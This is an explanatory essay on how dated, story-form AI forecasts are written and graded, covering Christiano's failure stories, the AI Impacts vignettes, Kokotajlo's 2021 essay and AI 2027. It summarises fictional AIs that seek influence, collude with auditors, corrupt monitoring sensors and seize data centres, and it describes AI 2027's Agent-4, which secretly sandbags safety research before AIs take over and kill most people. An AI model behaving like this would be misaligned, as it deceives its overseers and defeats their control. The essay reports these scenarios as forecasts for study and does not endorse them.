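# How detailed, dated AI forecasts in story form are written

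## What a dated AI narrative is and how the form began

A dated AI narrative is a forecast about artificial intelligence written as a story. The writer describes future events in order, gives the month or year of each stretch, and includes figures such as how much electricity data centres draw, how far one company leads another, or how many people turn up to a protest. Few people have written one at length. The best known are Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021), *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, and *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026). Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI between the first two, has done more than anyone else to establish the form.

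When *AI 2027* came out, The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) described it as "rigorously researched science fiction" and discussed it alongside manifestos by others in the industry, such as *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 14,000-word essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. A manifesto can argue that AI will transform medicine without giving a year. *AI 2027* objects that claims about the future tend to be vague, and tries to be as concrete and quantitative as possible.

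In the late 2026 chapter of AI 2027, OpenBrain, a fictional company invented to avoid singling out a real one, releases Agent-1-mini, a model that costs a tenth as much as its predecessor. The stock market has gone up 30% over the year. Junior software engineers struggle to find work, and 10,000 people march against AI in Washington. A panel of figures lists OpenBrain's 2026 revenue as $35 billion, its spending on computing as $40 billion, and the peak power draw of all the world's AI as 38 gigawatts. In the next chapter, January 2027, a new model, Agent-2, lets OpenBrain improve its algorithms three times as fast as it could without AI.

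Because that last kind of figure sounds vague, the scenario defines it. A company with an "AI R&D progress multiplier" of 1.5 makes as much research progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The definition covers the whole research process, including the time experiments take to run. It tells outsiders what to measure, though they would still have trouble measuring it.

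A dated AI narrative needs more than dates. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published *Advanced AI* (2025), by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, a set of five scenarios whose chapters also carry dates, starting with "mid 2025 – early 2026". But the team found its plots in a quite different way. By the Centre's account, it began with 25 factors that could change high-stakes decisions about AI, cut them to nine that seemed reasonably independent of each other, and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI has sped up AI research at least threefold or whether at least 20 countries have signed a binding safety agreement. The nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team threw out those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest into about ten stories. The published version, *The future of AI*, has two endings for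 each of its five scenarios and sorts them by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete.

The team considered attaching likelihoods to its scenarios and decided against it. It even dropped one combination that it did not consider unlikely, a world in which anyone can download powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because stories about misuse seemed more useful to policymakers. That makes sense for testing a policy against a range of futures. It would make no sense in the first ending of *AI 2027*, where the authors were trying to predict and so wrote down whatever seemed most plausible to them at each point. A scenario set gives readers a spread of possibilities with no odds on them, whereas a dated narrative gives them one path that they can later check against events.

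### Median, mode, time horizon, takeoff

Four terms come up constantly in this literature, two of them about dates and two about AI.

A forecaster's *median date* for an event is the date by which it is as likely as not to have happened. The *modal date* is the single most likely date or year. The two can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives some milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years and "never". The mode is 2027, the year with the highest chance. The median is 2029, because the chances add up to 45% by the end of 2028 and 55% by the end of 2029. Anyone who thinks a technology might come soon but might also take decades will have a gap like this. *AI 2027* added a note in November 2025 saying that 2027 had been its most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an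 AI as capable as people across the board), and that its medians had been somewhat later.

A *time horizon* measures an AI's ability in units of human working time. Testers give an AI tasks, work out how long each one takes a skilled person, and find the task length at which the AI succeeds at a chosen rate, most often 50%. An AI with a 50% time horizon of one hour can do about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The horizon is shorter if testers require a higher success rate. Forecasters like this measure because they can plot it over time and extend the line to estimate when AI will reach a given horizon, though the line may not stay straight.

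*Takeoff* is the period between AI that automates AI research and AI far beyond human ability. People disagree enormously about how long it will last. The Centre for Future Generations used the label "discontinuous take-off" for a case in which a developer goes from half-automated research to superintelligence in less than a month. *AI 2027* has the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outdoing every human at every task in one year. It adds that this could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower, which gives a range from roughly ten weeks to five years. In a dated story, the length the writer chooses determines whether a government has time to pass a law.

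### Failure stories without dates

People who worry about AI already had a habit of telling each other how things might go wrong, and the form grew out of it. The best-known example before 2021 is *What failure looks like*, which Paul Christiano posted on 17 March 2019. Christiano is a researcher in alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want). He offered the post as a more realistic picture than the stereotype of a malicious machine that catches its makers by surprise.

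Christiano told it in two parts. In the first, which he called "going out with a whimper," AI makes society much better at reaching goals that it can measure but does little for goals that it can't. For example, it is much easier to measure reported crime than how much crime the police have prevented. So police forces use powerful AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer, and over time they do this by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. The same thing happens in companies and legislatures. People really do get richer for a while, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

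In the second part, the bang, training tries huge numbers of ways for an AI to behave and keeps the ones that score well. An AI that seeks influence will also score well, since good scores are a way to get it, so training could preserve such an AI without anyone intending it. These systems make themselves useful and look harmless for as long as people could still recover from a mass failure of automation. Then, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, some of them stop cooperating, the disruption spreads to others, and people never regain control.

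Christiano indicates time only with phrases like "over time", "for a while" and "eventually". He did not need dates, because his argument is about a mechanism that would work in 2030 or in 2080. He also warned, correctly, that any precise vision of catastrophe "will necessarily be highly unlikely", and anyone who writes a dated narrative has to accept this. But leaving out dates makes it hard for a reader who returns five years later to tell whether the story is on track.

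By mid-April 2021 he had posted a second one, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which has more of a plot. Machine learning systems take over factories, finance and weapons design, and soon people can no longer tell whether a factory layout or an investment is any good, so they judge by results. Sometimes the results are fake, as when a financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme or a factory colludes with its auditors. People respond competently. They punish the fraud in training, audit the auditors and put up more cameras, and each fix works. But the monitoring systems, all built and maintained by AI, become as hard to understand as the things they monitor. In the end the machines corrupt the sensors and seize the data centres, and from then on every report shows good news while the humans are dead or powerless.

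In Christiano's story, alignment is harder than he expected, society handles AI better, and the outcome is worse. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. After the story he discussed ways to vary it. One of the most important was speed, or whether the world would take three months, three years or 30 years to get from "kind-of-weird" to the singularity, meaning runaway progress by machines. He guessed somewhere between three and 30 years. He set the story near three years, which felt a bit fast to him, and he thought a much faster takeoff would make it much scarier.

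He described the text as the latest in "a long journey of gradually-improving stories". A wider community had helped refine these stories by pointing out the parts that made no sense. AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI, held an event where people did much the same thing.

### The vignettes workshop of June 2021

Some months before June 2021, the group held a trial "Vignettes Day", which John Salvatier had suggested. The organisers used *vignette* to mean a short, concrete and plausible future history of AI. In April 2021 the group also opened a public collection, *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021), which listed the drafts alongside mainstream entertainment. It left most of the drafts open for comment and asked readers to object to departures from realism. Readers could filter the list by theme or by type of scenario, such as "fast takeoff", "government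 project" or "brain emulations".

The organisers thought the trial had been fun and interesting, and on 15 June they announced a bigger version. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) invited people to meet online on Friday 25 and Saturday 26 June, from 10 am to about 4 pm California time. Kokotajlo, who worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, ran the workshop with Katja Grace of AI Impacts. People could come on Friday if they considered it work, on Saturday if they considered it play, or on both days if they were keen.

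As the plan's first step, each participant tried to write a plausible future history of the world, focused on AI. Participants didn't need talent or realistic views about the future, since the point was to write down whatever views they had and then improve them. Anyone who didn't want to write a story could come just to criticise.

Next, the participants read each other's drafts and challenged the implausible parts. Kokotajlo gave two sample objections. One was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" In the other, a critic reads a draft in which twenty nations promise each other not to build AI agents, and wants to hear more about why and how they would do this. The first objection applies when a writer has left an important actor idle, which is easy to do in a story about laboratories. The second applies when a writer has announced an event without explaining it. A critic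 can raise either one by looking at the situation in the draft and asking what people would do in it, without a theory of when AGI will come or how hard alignment is.

The writers then revised their drafts and repeated the process. The fourth step was for everyone to better understand their own views of how advanced AI might develop. The last step, given in brackets with a "maybe", was to add the story to the AI Impacts collection. The finished text was close to a by-product at this stage, because most of the benefit was supposed to go to the person who had to answer the objections.

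In October 2021 the group wrote the procedure up as a standing method in AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021). By then it had run two small workshops, presumably the trial day and the June event. The method has four steps:

1. Write draft vignettes.
2. Ask for comments on their realism.
3. Change the drafts in response.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the complaints about realism die down.

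AI Impacts acknowledged that it had "no particular systematic method" for making sure that the scenarios people chose in the first step were an unbiased selection. Participants wrote what occurred to them. AI Impacts hoped that a fuller collection would make up for this by covering more of the possibilities, but two small workshops can't cover much, and the people who come to an online event about AI futures probably share many assumptions.

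The stopping rule also has a problem, because a writer can satisfy it by being vague. A draft is finished when critics run out of objections. The writer can get there by finding a better answer to the question about the US government, but also by leaving out details that critics could dispute, such as dates and a budget. Nothing in the four steps encourages the writer to include numbers.

### Pepi, and what it leaves open

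Grace wrote one of the 2021 vignettes herself. It is about Pepi, a hand-sized disk that looks like a decorative hockey puck and arrives in 2025. Everyone buys one, and people carry it around while it watches and listens to everything. It makes useful suggestions, such as trying the omelette, or stopping after one more shirt to leave time for a smoothie on the way back to the car. Its makers trained it on a vast number of recorded conversations until it could say what a person would say, and then to say what the other person was glad to hear. Nobody fully understands how it thinks. It has no face and never says "I", because people don't want someone around all the time.

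People come to suspect that Pepi has aims of its own, and they build a second kind of AI, the Peeperi, to watch it. Most people assume that the Peeperi have bad aims too. But there are thousands of them, trained separately, so their bad aims should differ, and they watch each other as well as Pepi. A Peeper earns a reward for reporting misbehaviour if others report the same thing without communicating with it. Other systems, which also have aims of their own, design the rewards. Educated people call the arrangement "the morass". Grace ends by explaining that it might work because the Peeperi know at least as much about the mind they watch as that mind knows about itself, whereas a human overseer always knows less about a worker's situation than the worker does.

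The story is very good on oversight, and it's funnier than anything that came later, but it has few specifics as a forecast. Grace gives one date, 2025, and one interval, the three months between new versions of Pepi. She doesn't name a maker or a country, or say how many Pepis there are, what one costs, how much computing power they need, or whether the Peeperi appear in 2026 or 2040. No government does anything. The story ends with the morass in place, so readers don't learn whether it holds.

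*AI 2027* also has AI systems that watch other AI systems, and it shows what dates add to the story. In September 2027, copies of OpenBrain's older model, Agent-3, check the work of the newer and much cleverer Agent-4. They notice that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when they add random noise to it, as if it had been trying to do the work badly. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. The company's leaders hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and their Chinese rival is just two months behind. In October, somebody leaks the team's memo to the New York Times.

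The ending of *AI 2027* depends heavily on OpenBrain's lead being only two months. With a two-year lead, OpenBrain could stop to investigate without falling behind, and the same discovery would probably lead to a different ending. Grace never has to decide how far ahead Pepi's makers are, so her story doesn't raise the question of whether they could switch Pepi off without falling behind. Her critics had no stated lead to dispute, whereas a reader of *AI 2027* can dispute both the two months and whether a company in that position would behave as OpenBrain does.

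Kokotajlo wrote his own story for the workshop, *What 2026 looks like*, and posted it that August. It begins in 2022. In the introduction, he praised Christiano's stories but complained that they "don't give dates, or durations, or any numbers at all really", although the second does say how long it takes in the notes at the end. He also quoted Buck Shlegeris, another researcher in the field, who wanted someone to describe the world, including its GDP, in each year from then until AI started to improve itself explosively. Shlegeris said he didn't know how to write even one consistent version, except for a ridiculously fast takeoff.

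## What 2026 Looks Like, written one year at a time

Kokotajlo's method avoids Shlegeris's difficulty because the writer never has to think up the whole path at once. He wrote a history of 2022, then assumed it had all happened and wrote 2023, and so on to 2026. Forecasters call this kind of assumption *conditioning*. He wrote the first half at the workshop and the second half, which he found harder, afterwards. He posted *What 2026 looks like* on 6 August 2021.

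At each step, the writer answers an ordinary forecasting question about what will probably happen in the next twelve months, given the story so far. But the chances multiply, so if each of the five years had an even chance of being broadly right given the years before it, the whole story would have about a 3% chance of being broadly right. A writer can choose the most likely continuation every time and still write a story that is almost certainly wrong somewhere. Kokotajlo knew this and wrote that he expected the real world to diverge from his story quickly.

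So he set himself a different test. The trajectory had to be "as realistic (to me) as I can currently manage", meaning that he knew of no other that was similarly detailed and clearly more plausible to him. A story with a 3% chance passes if every similarly detailed alternative he can think of is less likely. The level of detail has to be similar because a forecast that AI will improve somewhat by 2026 is far more probable than any story but not very informative. The test's weakness is that only Kokotajlo could apply it, and only to the alternatives he had thought of. The next day he posted a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum under a longer title, *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. He was using "median" loosely, since a whole history can't have a median the way a date can.

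He also gave a reason for writing in chronological order. Most authors, he wrote, start with an idea of the ending and arrange the story to reach it, whereas real events unfold from past to future, with no aim of entertaining anyone or proving a point. An author who needs a machine to seize power in the last chapter will be tempted to make the guards careless in the third. Having to finish 2023 before thinking about 2024 gives the author less reason to do that.

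The argument is good but limited, because a writer who has chosen the trends behind a story already has a rough idea of where it is heading. Kokotajlo later described the trends and models he was using as the skeleton of the story, and said that they already pointed to an AI takeover. For the cost of training, he started from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, but assumed that costs would fall about 50% faster than she expected in the near term and that companies would be a bit less willing to spend. By 2025 in the story, computing for large models costs a tenth of what it did in 2020 and training needs a tenth as much of it, so a model that would have cost a billion dollars costs ten million.

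### What 2023 and 2024 take from the year before

Three developments from the story's 2022 carry into the next year. The big companies have models like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text model, but trained on images as well. People pay for chatbots, which are fun and erratic. And programmers have begun to build what Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies", programs that call a language model many times and give each call a small job, as an office divides work among clerks. One part might receive the request "Buy me a USB stick" and pass it to another part that searches the web and compares prices. None of this is very useful yet, but the hype is building.

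In 2023 all three get bigger. The largest models have about half a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Training them takes a year, hundreds of millions of dollars, and a significant fraction of the chips that Nvidia and others make. Customers were already paying in 2022, so revenue now covers the cost of training within a year or so. The hype is "insane", and venture capital pours into startups that build apps out of bureaucracies. Most of the apps don't work, but enough do to keep the others going.

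The 2024 entry starts from the limits reached in 2023. Models are already so expensive that nobody trains a substantially bigger one, and companies spend their money on refining the models they have. A few more apps start working, but the hype fades because the expectations of the past two years were unrealistic. The chip shortage begins to ease because the industry has had time to build new factories. Developers get models to write notes to themselves as they work, but their output wanders off topic and turns into gibberish.

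Kokotajlo starts 2025 from that last failure. Companies try to make models run longer before they answer, and they train whole bureaucracies by trial and error. This produces an AI that plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts. In 2026 the same technology finally makes AI assistants work.

Mistakes get passed on too. The story's "new chip shortage" in 2026 assumes that the old one ended, which it didn't. Conditioning also doesn't guarantee that the years are consistent with each other. In the 2025 chapter, Kokotajlo says that models are already "trillions of parameters big", although he had put the largest at half a trillion in 2023 and had nothing much bigger arriving in 2024. According to a note, the 2023 figure leaves out a type of model with much higher counts. That may explain the jump, but he doesn't say so.

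He admitted that the work was rough. He had to make things up to get enough detail, and repeatedly asking himself what would really happen made it "painfully obvious" how little he knew. At numerous points a step seemed implausible to him, but he couldn't think of a better one and moved on. He didn't mark these steps, so a reader who grades the story today can't tell which claims he believed and which he kept for lack of a better idea.

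Commenters found at least one weak step. Kokotajlo had written that most Americans would get their news from sites like Twitter and Reddit by 2024. Katja Grace objected that many people over 40 still used television, radio and print. He added her objection to the text and conceded that he didn't know whether the figure would pass 50%. But he didn't change the plot about AI propaganda, which turned out to be his biggest miss.

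### Why he published only up to 2026

In August 2021 he said he was posting the first five years to get feedback that would help him with 2027. He said he would keep going until the story reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc.", but he never published the rest.

He gave a fuller explanation in a review that he added to *What 2026 looks like* after ChatGPT came out. He had an unfinished draft of 2027 in which AI takes over, but he found takeover difficult and confusing to write about and wanted to get the earlier years online first. His median date for advanced AI at the time was around 2029, and the draft would probably have reached the singularity in 2028 or 2029. When he announced *AI 2027* in 2025, he said more bluntly that he had "chickened out". He also faced a practical obstacle, because OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the essay and he was limited in what he could speculate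 about in public while he worked there, according to *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten.

Kokotajlo came to think that stopping there had misled people. Readers who expected advanced AI to take another twenty years or more told him that the story seemed about right. He thought they had missed what it implied, because those events in real life would be strong evidence that something drastic was close. In the review he asked such readers to name an ability that AI would need to automate AI research or take over, and that the AIs of his 2026 lacked even in a weak form. One reader replied that he expected AGI in the mid-2030s, and their exchange turned into an argument about whether machines could take the planet Mercury apart.

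The decision also affects his track record, because people have graded only predictions from the five years he published. His boldest prediction, a takeover in 2027, was in a draft that nobody else could score.

### The record, claim by claim

Collier (2026) went through the essay with Kokotajlo for the magazine Asterisk in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The table is based on their account of what happened and the dates from Astral Codex Ten, with a few additions.

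| Claim in the 2021 essay | Date in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The US and China fight over chips, with export controls and tariffs | Under way in 2024 | The US restricted chip exports in late 2022 |
| AI plays Diplomacy as well as human experts | 2025 | Late 2022, with Cicero, against people who didn't know they were playing an AI |
| The biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train | 2023 | Costs passed $100 million by 2023 |
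| The largest training run uses about 5×10²⁵ arithmetic operations | 2024 | xAI trained Grok-2 with about 3×10²⁵ in 2024 |
| Models write notes to themselves (chain of thought) | 2024, working badly | OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason this way, in September 2024 |
| The chip shortage eases as new factories open | 2024 | The shortage got worse, and most of the new factories were late |
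| AI propaganda surges | 2024 to 2026 | No surge on that scale that anyone can show |
| The internet splits into territories with their own politics and software | 2026 | It didn't |
| Chatbots in each territory take on its politics | 2026 | Mostly wrong: models from different countries give similar answers |
| Chatbots talk about their feelings, and companies adjust what they say | 2026 | Partly right |
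| AI assistants become useful for serious work | 2026 | About on time |

Some of the story's predictions came true in a different way than it described. In Kokotajlo's story, companies build agents by training language models to play games. In fact, he told Collier, they trained them on mathematics, coding and web research. Diplomacy had little to do with it, and he thought Cicero was "kind of cheating", since its makers believed that people who knew they were facing an AI could trick it into giving up its resources. He had also imagined assistants that would play video games with their owners. That would be very expensive, because the model has to process so many images, and it wouldn't bring in much revenue. He said he should have done more rough calculations about the business side.

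On propaganda, he said he had "basically missed this". In 2021, many technology companies seemed to be openly on the left and to be moderating their platforms accordingly. He extended that trend and added a backlash in which people on the right build their own internet. Instead, the companies did less of this moderation, and some switched sides. He still wouldn't rule out that there was as much hidden propaganda as he had predicted, because people who run bot farms don't publish their results.

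The claims about chatbots' feelings are harder to judge. Kokotajlo predicted that companies would begin with stock denials, that users would find these boring, and that competition would push companies towards chatbots that said more interesting things about themselves. The denials did come first, and companies have since moved away from them in different directions. Collier doubted that the market was the cause, since Anthropic and xAI seemed to have chosen their chatbots' personalities out of conviction. Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably put too much weight on market forces.

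### How far the score depends on the scorer

The most systematic grading is Spicer's (2025) *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*. He picked out everything he considered a meaningful prediction in the 2022, 2023 and 2024 chapters, and gave each one 2 points if it was clearly right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was clearly wrong. He marked seven of nine as right for 2022, five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. In total, 19 of 35 (54%) were right, nine were ambiguous or near misses, and seven were wrong. (His printed totals for the last two groups are each one too low.) One would expect the hit rate to fall in a story where each year builds on the one before, though forecasts usually get worse with distance anyway.

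Spicer spent about an hour on the grading, less than two minutes per prediction, and mostly went by intuition. He also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something prescient with no trend to go on, and multiplied this by its score for correctness. A near miss on the hardest kind of claim earns 5 points under this rule, while a correct statement of expert consensus earns 4, so the rule favours writers who take risks. Kokotajlo averaged 3.37. The research group Arb had used the same scale on older futurists and given Isaac Asimov 2.50, but Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average, and Spicer called the comparison somewhat unfair.

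Graders who like the essay disagree about particular claims. Spicer listed the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the essay's three most impressive. Collier counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo didn't dispute that grade. Spicer also marked the essay's figure for the largest training run as correct, but cited a model that had used less than a tenth of that computing. A commenter pointed this out and suggested Grok-2, which fits much better, so the claim was probably fine.

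People disagree more sharply about the revenue claim, another of Spicer's top three. Collier supports it by citing OpenAI's revenue, which had reached $2 billion or more a year by the end of 2023. The user scruiser, in a forum thread titled *Came across this fuckin disaster on Ye Olde LinkedIn*, called Spicer's grading far too generous and laughed at this claim in particular, arguing that AI companies still lose money on every customer. But Kokotajlo had compared revenue with the cost of training. A company can earn back the cost of training a model and still lose money after paying its staff and running the model. Scruiser is a hostile, anonymous grader and is probably wrong here, but the disagreement shows that a grade can depend heavily on how someone reads one short sentence.

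Retellings also change the claims. On the *AI 2027* website, Kokotajlo and his co-authors credit the essay with predicting "$100 million training runs" and "sweeping AI chip export controls". Kokotajlo wrote "hundreds of millions of dollars", which is a harder target to meet, and he mentioned export controls in half a sentence without calling them sweeping. The website also credits the essay with predicting chain of thought. He did foresee that models would write notes to themselves, but he expected this to work much worse in 2024 than it did, so a strict grader could give him half a point. Astral Codex Ten and Collier are too harsh on him about chips. Both treat the export controls as a prediction for 2024 that came true two years early, but he wrote only that the chip battle was in full swing in 2024, and it was.

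Graders also have to decide what counts as one prediction. Kokotajlo spends a large part of the 2024 and 2026 chapters on propaganda, censorship and the divided internet, which a grader can count as one wrong claim or as a dozen. Spicer tried using o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to extract the predictions. He accepted 23 of the 29 it found, including two he had overlooked, but it also merged claims that he thought should be separate. Its grades differed from his by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2, although he had web access and it did not. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) avoided part of this problem with the later scenario by comparing how fast quantities were changing with how fast the scenario had predicted they would change.

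Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sorted the claims by subject and found that the technical ones held up while the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. That matches Spicer's impression that specific technical claims did better than claims about society. The pattern is plausible, because a forecaster can extend a line on a graph of computing power but has no such line for how a political party will react. But the way Nardo sorted the claims favors this result. Nardo counts the claim about chatbots that talk about their feelings, and companies that manage what they say, as a technical success, though it would fit at least as well under culture. Neither list includes the chip battle, a geopolitical claim that came true, and one of the clearest failures, the claim about chip factories, was about construction.

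None of these graders is both thorough and independent. Alexander had been volunteering on *AI 2027* for months when he wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", though he immediately noted the errors on chips, Diplomacy and propaganda. Collier graded the essay in an interview with its author. Spicer revised several marks after showing them to Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, who didn't check them all and doesn't endorse them all. Nardo cites both the interview and Spicer's grading. Their agreement on the broad picture is some evidence that the essay was accurate, but weaker evidence than four separate verdicts would be.

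### How surprising the hits were

Even a fair score doesn't measure how hard the predictions were to make. Astral Codex Ten emphasises how little evidence there was in 2021, when hardly anyone outside research had used a language model and the models struggled to add single-digit numbers. Collier also remembers few people making such predictions. Kokotajlo is more modest. He told her that he had asked what the obvious next step would be for existing technology, and that he got somewhat lucky with the exact years. He also recalls that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic read the essay in 2021 and thought it seemed about right. If so, he was mostly writing down what a small group already expected. That is still a useful skill, since almost nobody outside the group expected it, but it is different from foreseeing what the experts didn't.

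A rival story from 2021 would help settle this. In the essay, Kokotajlo challenged anyone who held its errors against him to produce an equally detailed and more accurate trajectory from the same year, and said he would "bow deeply in respect" if they did. None of the people who graded the essay compared it with such a rival. The challenge is a little too convenient for him, because it excludes forecasters who made a few careful predictions with probabilities attached, and they may have been just as accurate. But without some comparison, we can't tell whether 19 out of 35 is remarkable or merely good.

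Collier found the record frightening and asked how much it should make her trust *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo answered "not zero, but not infinite either". *AI 2027* looks fewer years ahead, which makes prediction easier. But he also counted the changes each story has to get right. The 2021 essay goes from models that predict text to models that write it, then to chain of thought, then to agents. *AI 2027* adds large organisations of agents, models that never stop learning, entirely new designs and an intelligence explosion, and he thought it would be harder to get all of those right.

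## How AI 2027 was drafted and how its time steps shrink

On 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, the continuation he had promised in 2021. He had left OpenAI the year before and founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the future of AI. According to the project's *About Us* page, he wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, Larsen had founded an AI safety advocacy group, and Dean was finishing a master's degree at Harvard and specialised in forecasts about AI chips. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the text for style.

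In the story, AI agents improve steadily through 2025 and 2026, especially at writing code, and OpenBrain uses them to speed up its own research. Chinese spies steal its Agent-2 model in February 2027, which keeps China only a few months behind. OpenBrain automates coding in March, and by September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and is secretly working against the company. After somebody leaks the evidence, a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, AI systems gradually take over the economies and armies of both countries, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee has Agent-4 shut down, OpenBrain builds safer successors, and the United States and China sign a treaty. By 2030 people are settling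 the solar system under a world government that the United States controls.

### Two drafts

Lifland told the podcaster Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that he wrote the first version in early 2024, with a little help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined in the middle of that year. Kokotajlo told the journalist Sun (2025), in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, that in December 2024 the team wrote the draft that became the published scenario. Both dates are probably right, because the team wrote the story twice. They worked one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had in 2021, until they reached an ending. Then they treated the result as practice, scrapped it and started again, though Lifland says that many features of his first draft survived.

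Writing the story twice fixes one problem with conditioning. A writer who gets to 2027 may realise that some development there should have begun in 2025, and can add it in the next draft. But it also weakens Kokotajlo's argument for writing in chronological order. The team say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending, and I see no reason to doubt them, but they had the first draft's ending in mind when they wrote the second.

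When they reached the strangest parts of 2027, they paused to run role-play exercises and took ideas from what the players did.

Events overtook some of the drafting. Kokotajlo told Sun that the team had worried about having to predict the winner of the 2024 presidential election, until they realised it would be over before they published. An earlier draft also had California pass SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most advanced AI models. The bill failed, and the published story has no meaningful regulation of AI. Correcting a forecast before publishing it is reasonable, but it means nobody will count SB 1047 as a miss.

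Kokotajlo guessed that the 2021 essay took him two months working half-time, and that *AI 2027* took five people more than half a year working full-time. By those guesses, *AI 2027* would have taken at least thirty times as much work. Lifland counts only three people as full-time, so the ratio may be lower, though still large.

### Reviewers and a rewrite

The team sent drafts out for comment several times. In the largest round, at the end of December 2024, more than 100 people left comments, and the team spent the next couple of months responding to them. Those consulted included staff at Washington think tanks and in Congress. The AI Futures Project says that hundreds of people reviewed the text in all, and thanks nearly 80 of them by name. They include Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about current AI, and Buck Shlegeris, who in 2021 had wanted somebody to write this kind of year-by-year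 history. The people thanked had read a draft but did not necessarily believe the forecast. After publication the team kept asking for criticism, offering $100 for an error and at least $250 for changing their minds about a forecast enough that they would have written a substantially different story.

Alexander had been volunteering part-time since October 2024. He rewrote several drafts, including the final one, and Lifland thinks he contributed a lot to the scenario's success in relatively little time. His co-authors joke that he wrote the fun parts and they wrote the boring ones. Kokotajlo, who had distrusted stories written to entertain, told Sun that the events themselves remained the team's best guess.

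This division of labour protects the plot more than the tone. In the late 2026 chapter, people argue about whether AI will be bigger than social media, smartphones or fire. An editor could cut that line without changing any prediction, but readers would probably find the chapter less exciting and perhaps less convincing.

### From four months to one

The 2021 essay moved a year at a time. *AI 2027* starts with shorter steps and then narrows them further.

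| Part of the story | Chapters |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Mid 2025 and late 2025 |
| 2026 | Early, mid and late 2026 |
| 2027, up to the split | One for each month from January to October |
| Race ending | The rest of October 2027, then November and December, then 2028, 2029 and 2030 as whole years |
| Slowdown ending | The rest of October 2027, then every month until November 2028, then 2029 and 2030 as whole years |

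The growth of the AI R&D progress multiplier explains why the steps need to shrink. In early 2026 the multiplier is 1.5, so a four-month chapter contains about six months of ordinary progress in algorithms. By June 2027 it is 10, by August 25 and by September about 50. A single chapter covering June to September would have to contain eight or nine years of ordinary progress. Even with monthly chapters, the amount per chapter rises from three months in January to about four years in September. (Total progress speeds up only about half as much, because OpenBrain's supply of computing power grows at the normal rate.)

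Short steps also force the writers to keep asking how people would react. In February 2027, AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. In August, the White House has OpenBrain's employees wiretapped, and in October it puts officials on a committee that oversees the company. If one chapter had covered the whole year, the writers could have gone from a useful coding assistant to superintelligence and considered the government's response only once.

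### Finer detail about a less certain period

AI 2027 describes the year 2027 in the most detail, but in a box at the end of the 2026 chapters, the authors call their forecast up to that point substantially more grounded than what follows. Until then, they mostly extend straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, AI speeds up AI research, so they forecast faster progress than those trends imply, and they find the size of the speedup much harder to predict.

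AI 2027 gives a margin of about five times slower or faster, which is very wide for a story told in months. If everything from January 2027 on took five times as long, the October leak would come around the end of 2030. If it took a fifth of the time, the leak would come in the last week of February 2027. The months are therefore better read as an order of events with rough spacing than as firm dates.

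On their *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project puts the limit slightly later, at April 2027, which they call the last period that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". They think governments are unlikely to intervene significantly before a company automates research engineering, and companies are unlikely to become secure enough to keep Chinese spies out. After April, they expect major governments to consider extreme moves. So the speed of progress becomes hard to predict at the start of 2027, and politics becomes hard to predict a few months later.

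A second box, in October 2027, covers the strategy of the AI systems, which by this point are more capable than the best humans in most fields. The authors compare predicting this strategy to guessing the moves of a much stronger chess player. A weak player can predict that a grandmaster will win without being able to name any of the moves. The authors still described a specific strategy, because they thought the project would lose much of its value if they only claimed that the AI would find some way to win.

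Shorter steps also tend to make a story too normal. Lifland gave Filan the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who picks the most likely outcome for each month will never include such an event. Yet the chance of at least one in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, so a writer considering the two years as a whole should probably include one. The team tried to allow for this. Lifland now thinks they probably didn't do enough, although each extraordinary event they added would have been easy for critics to attack.

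### What has to fit into a month

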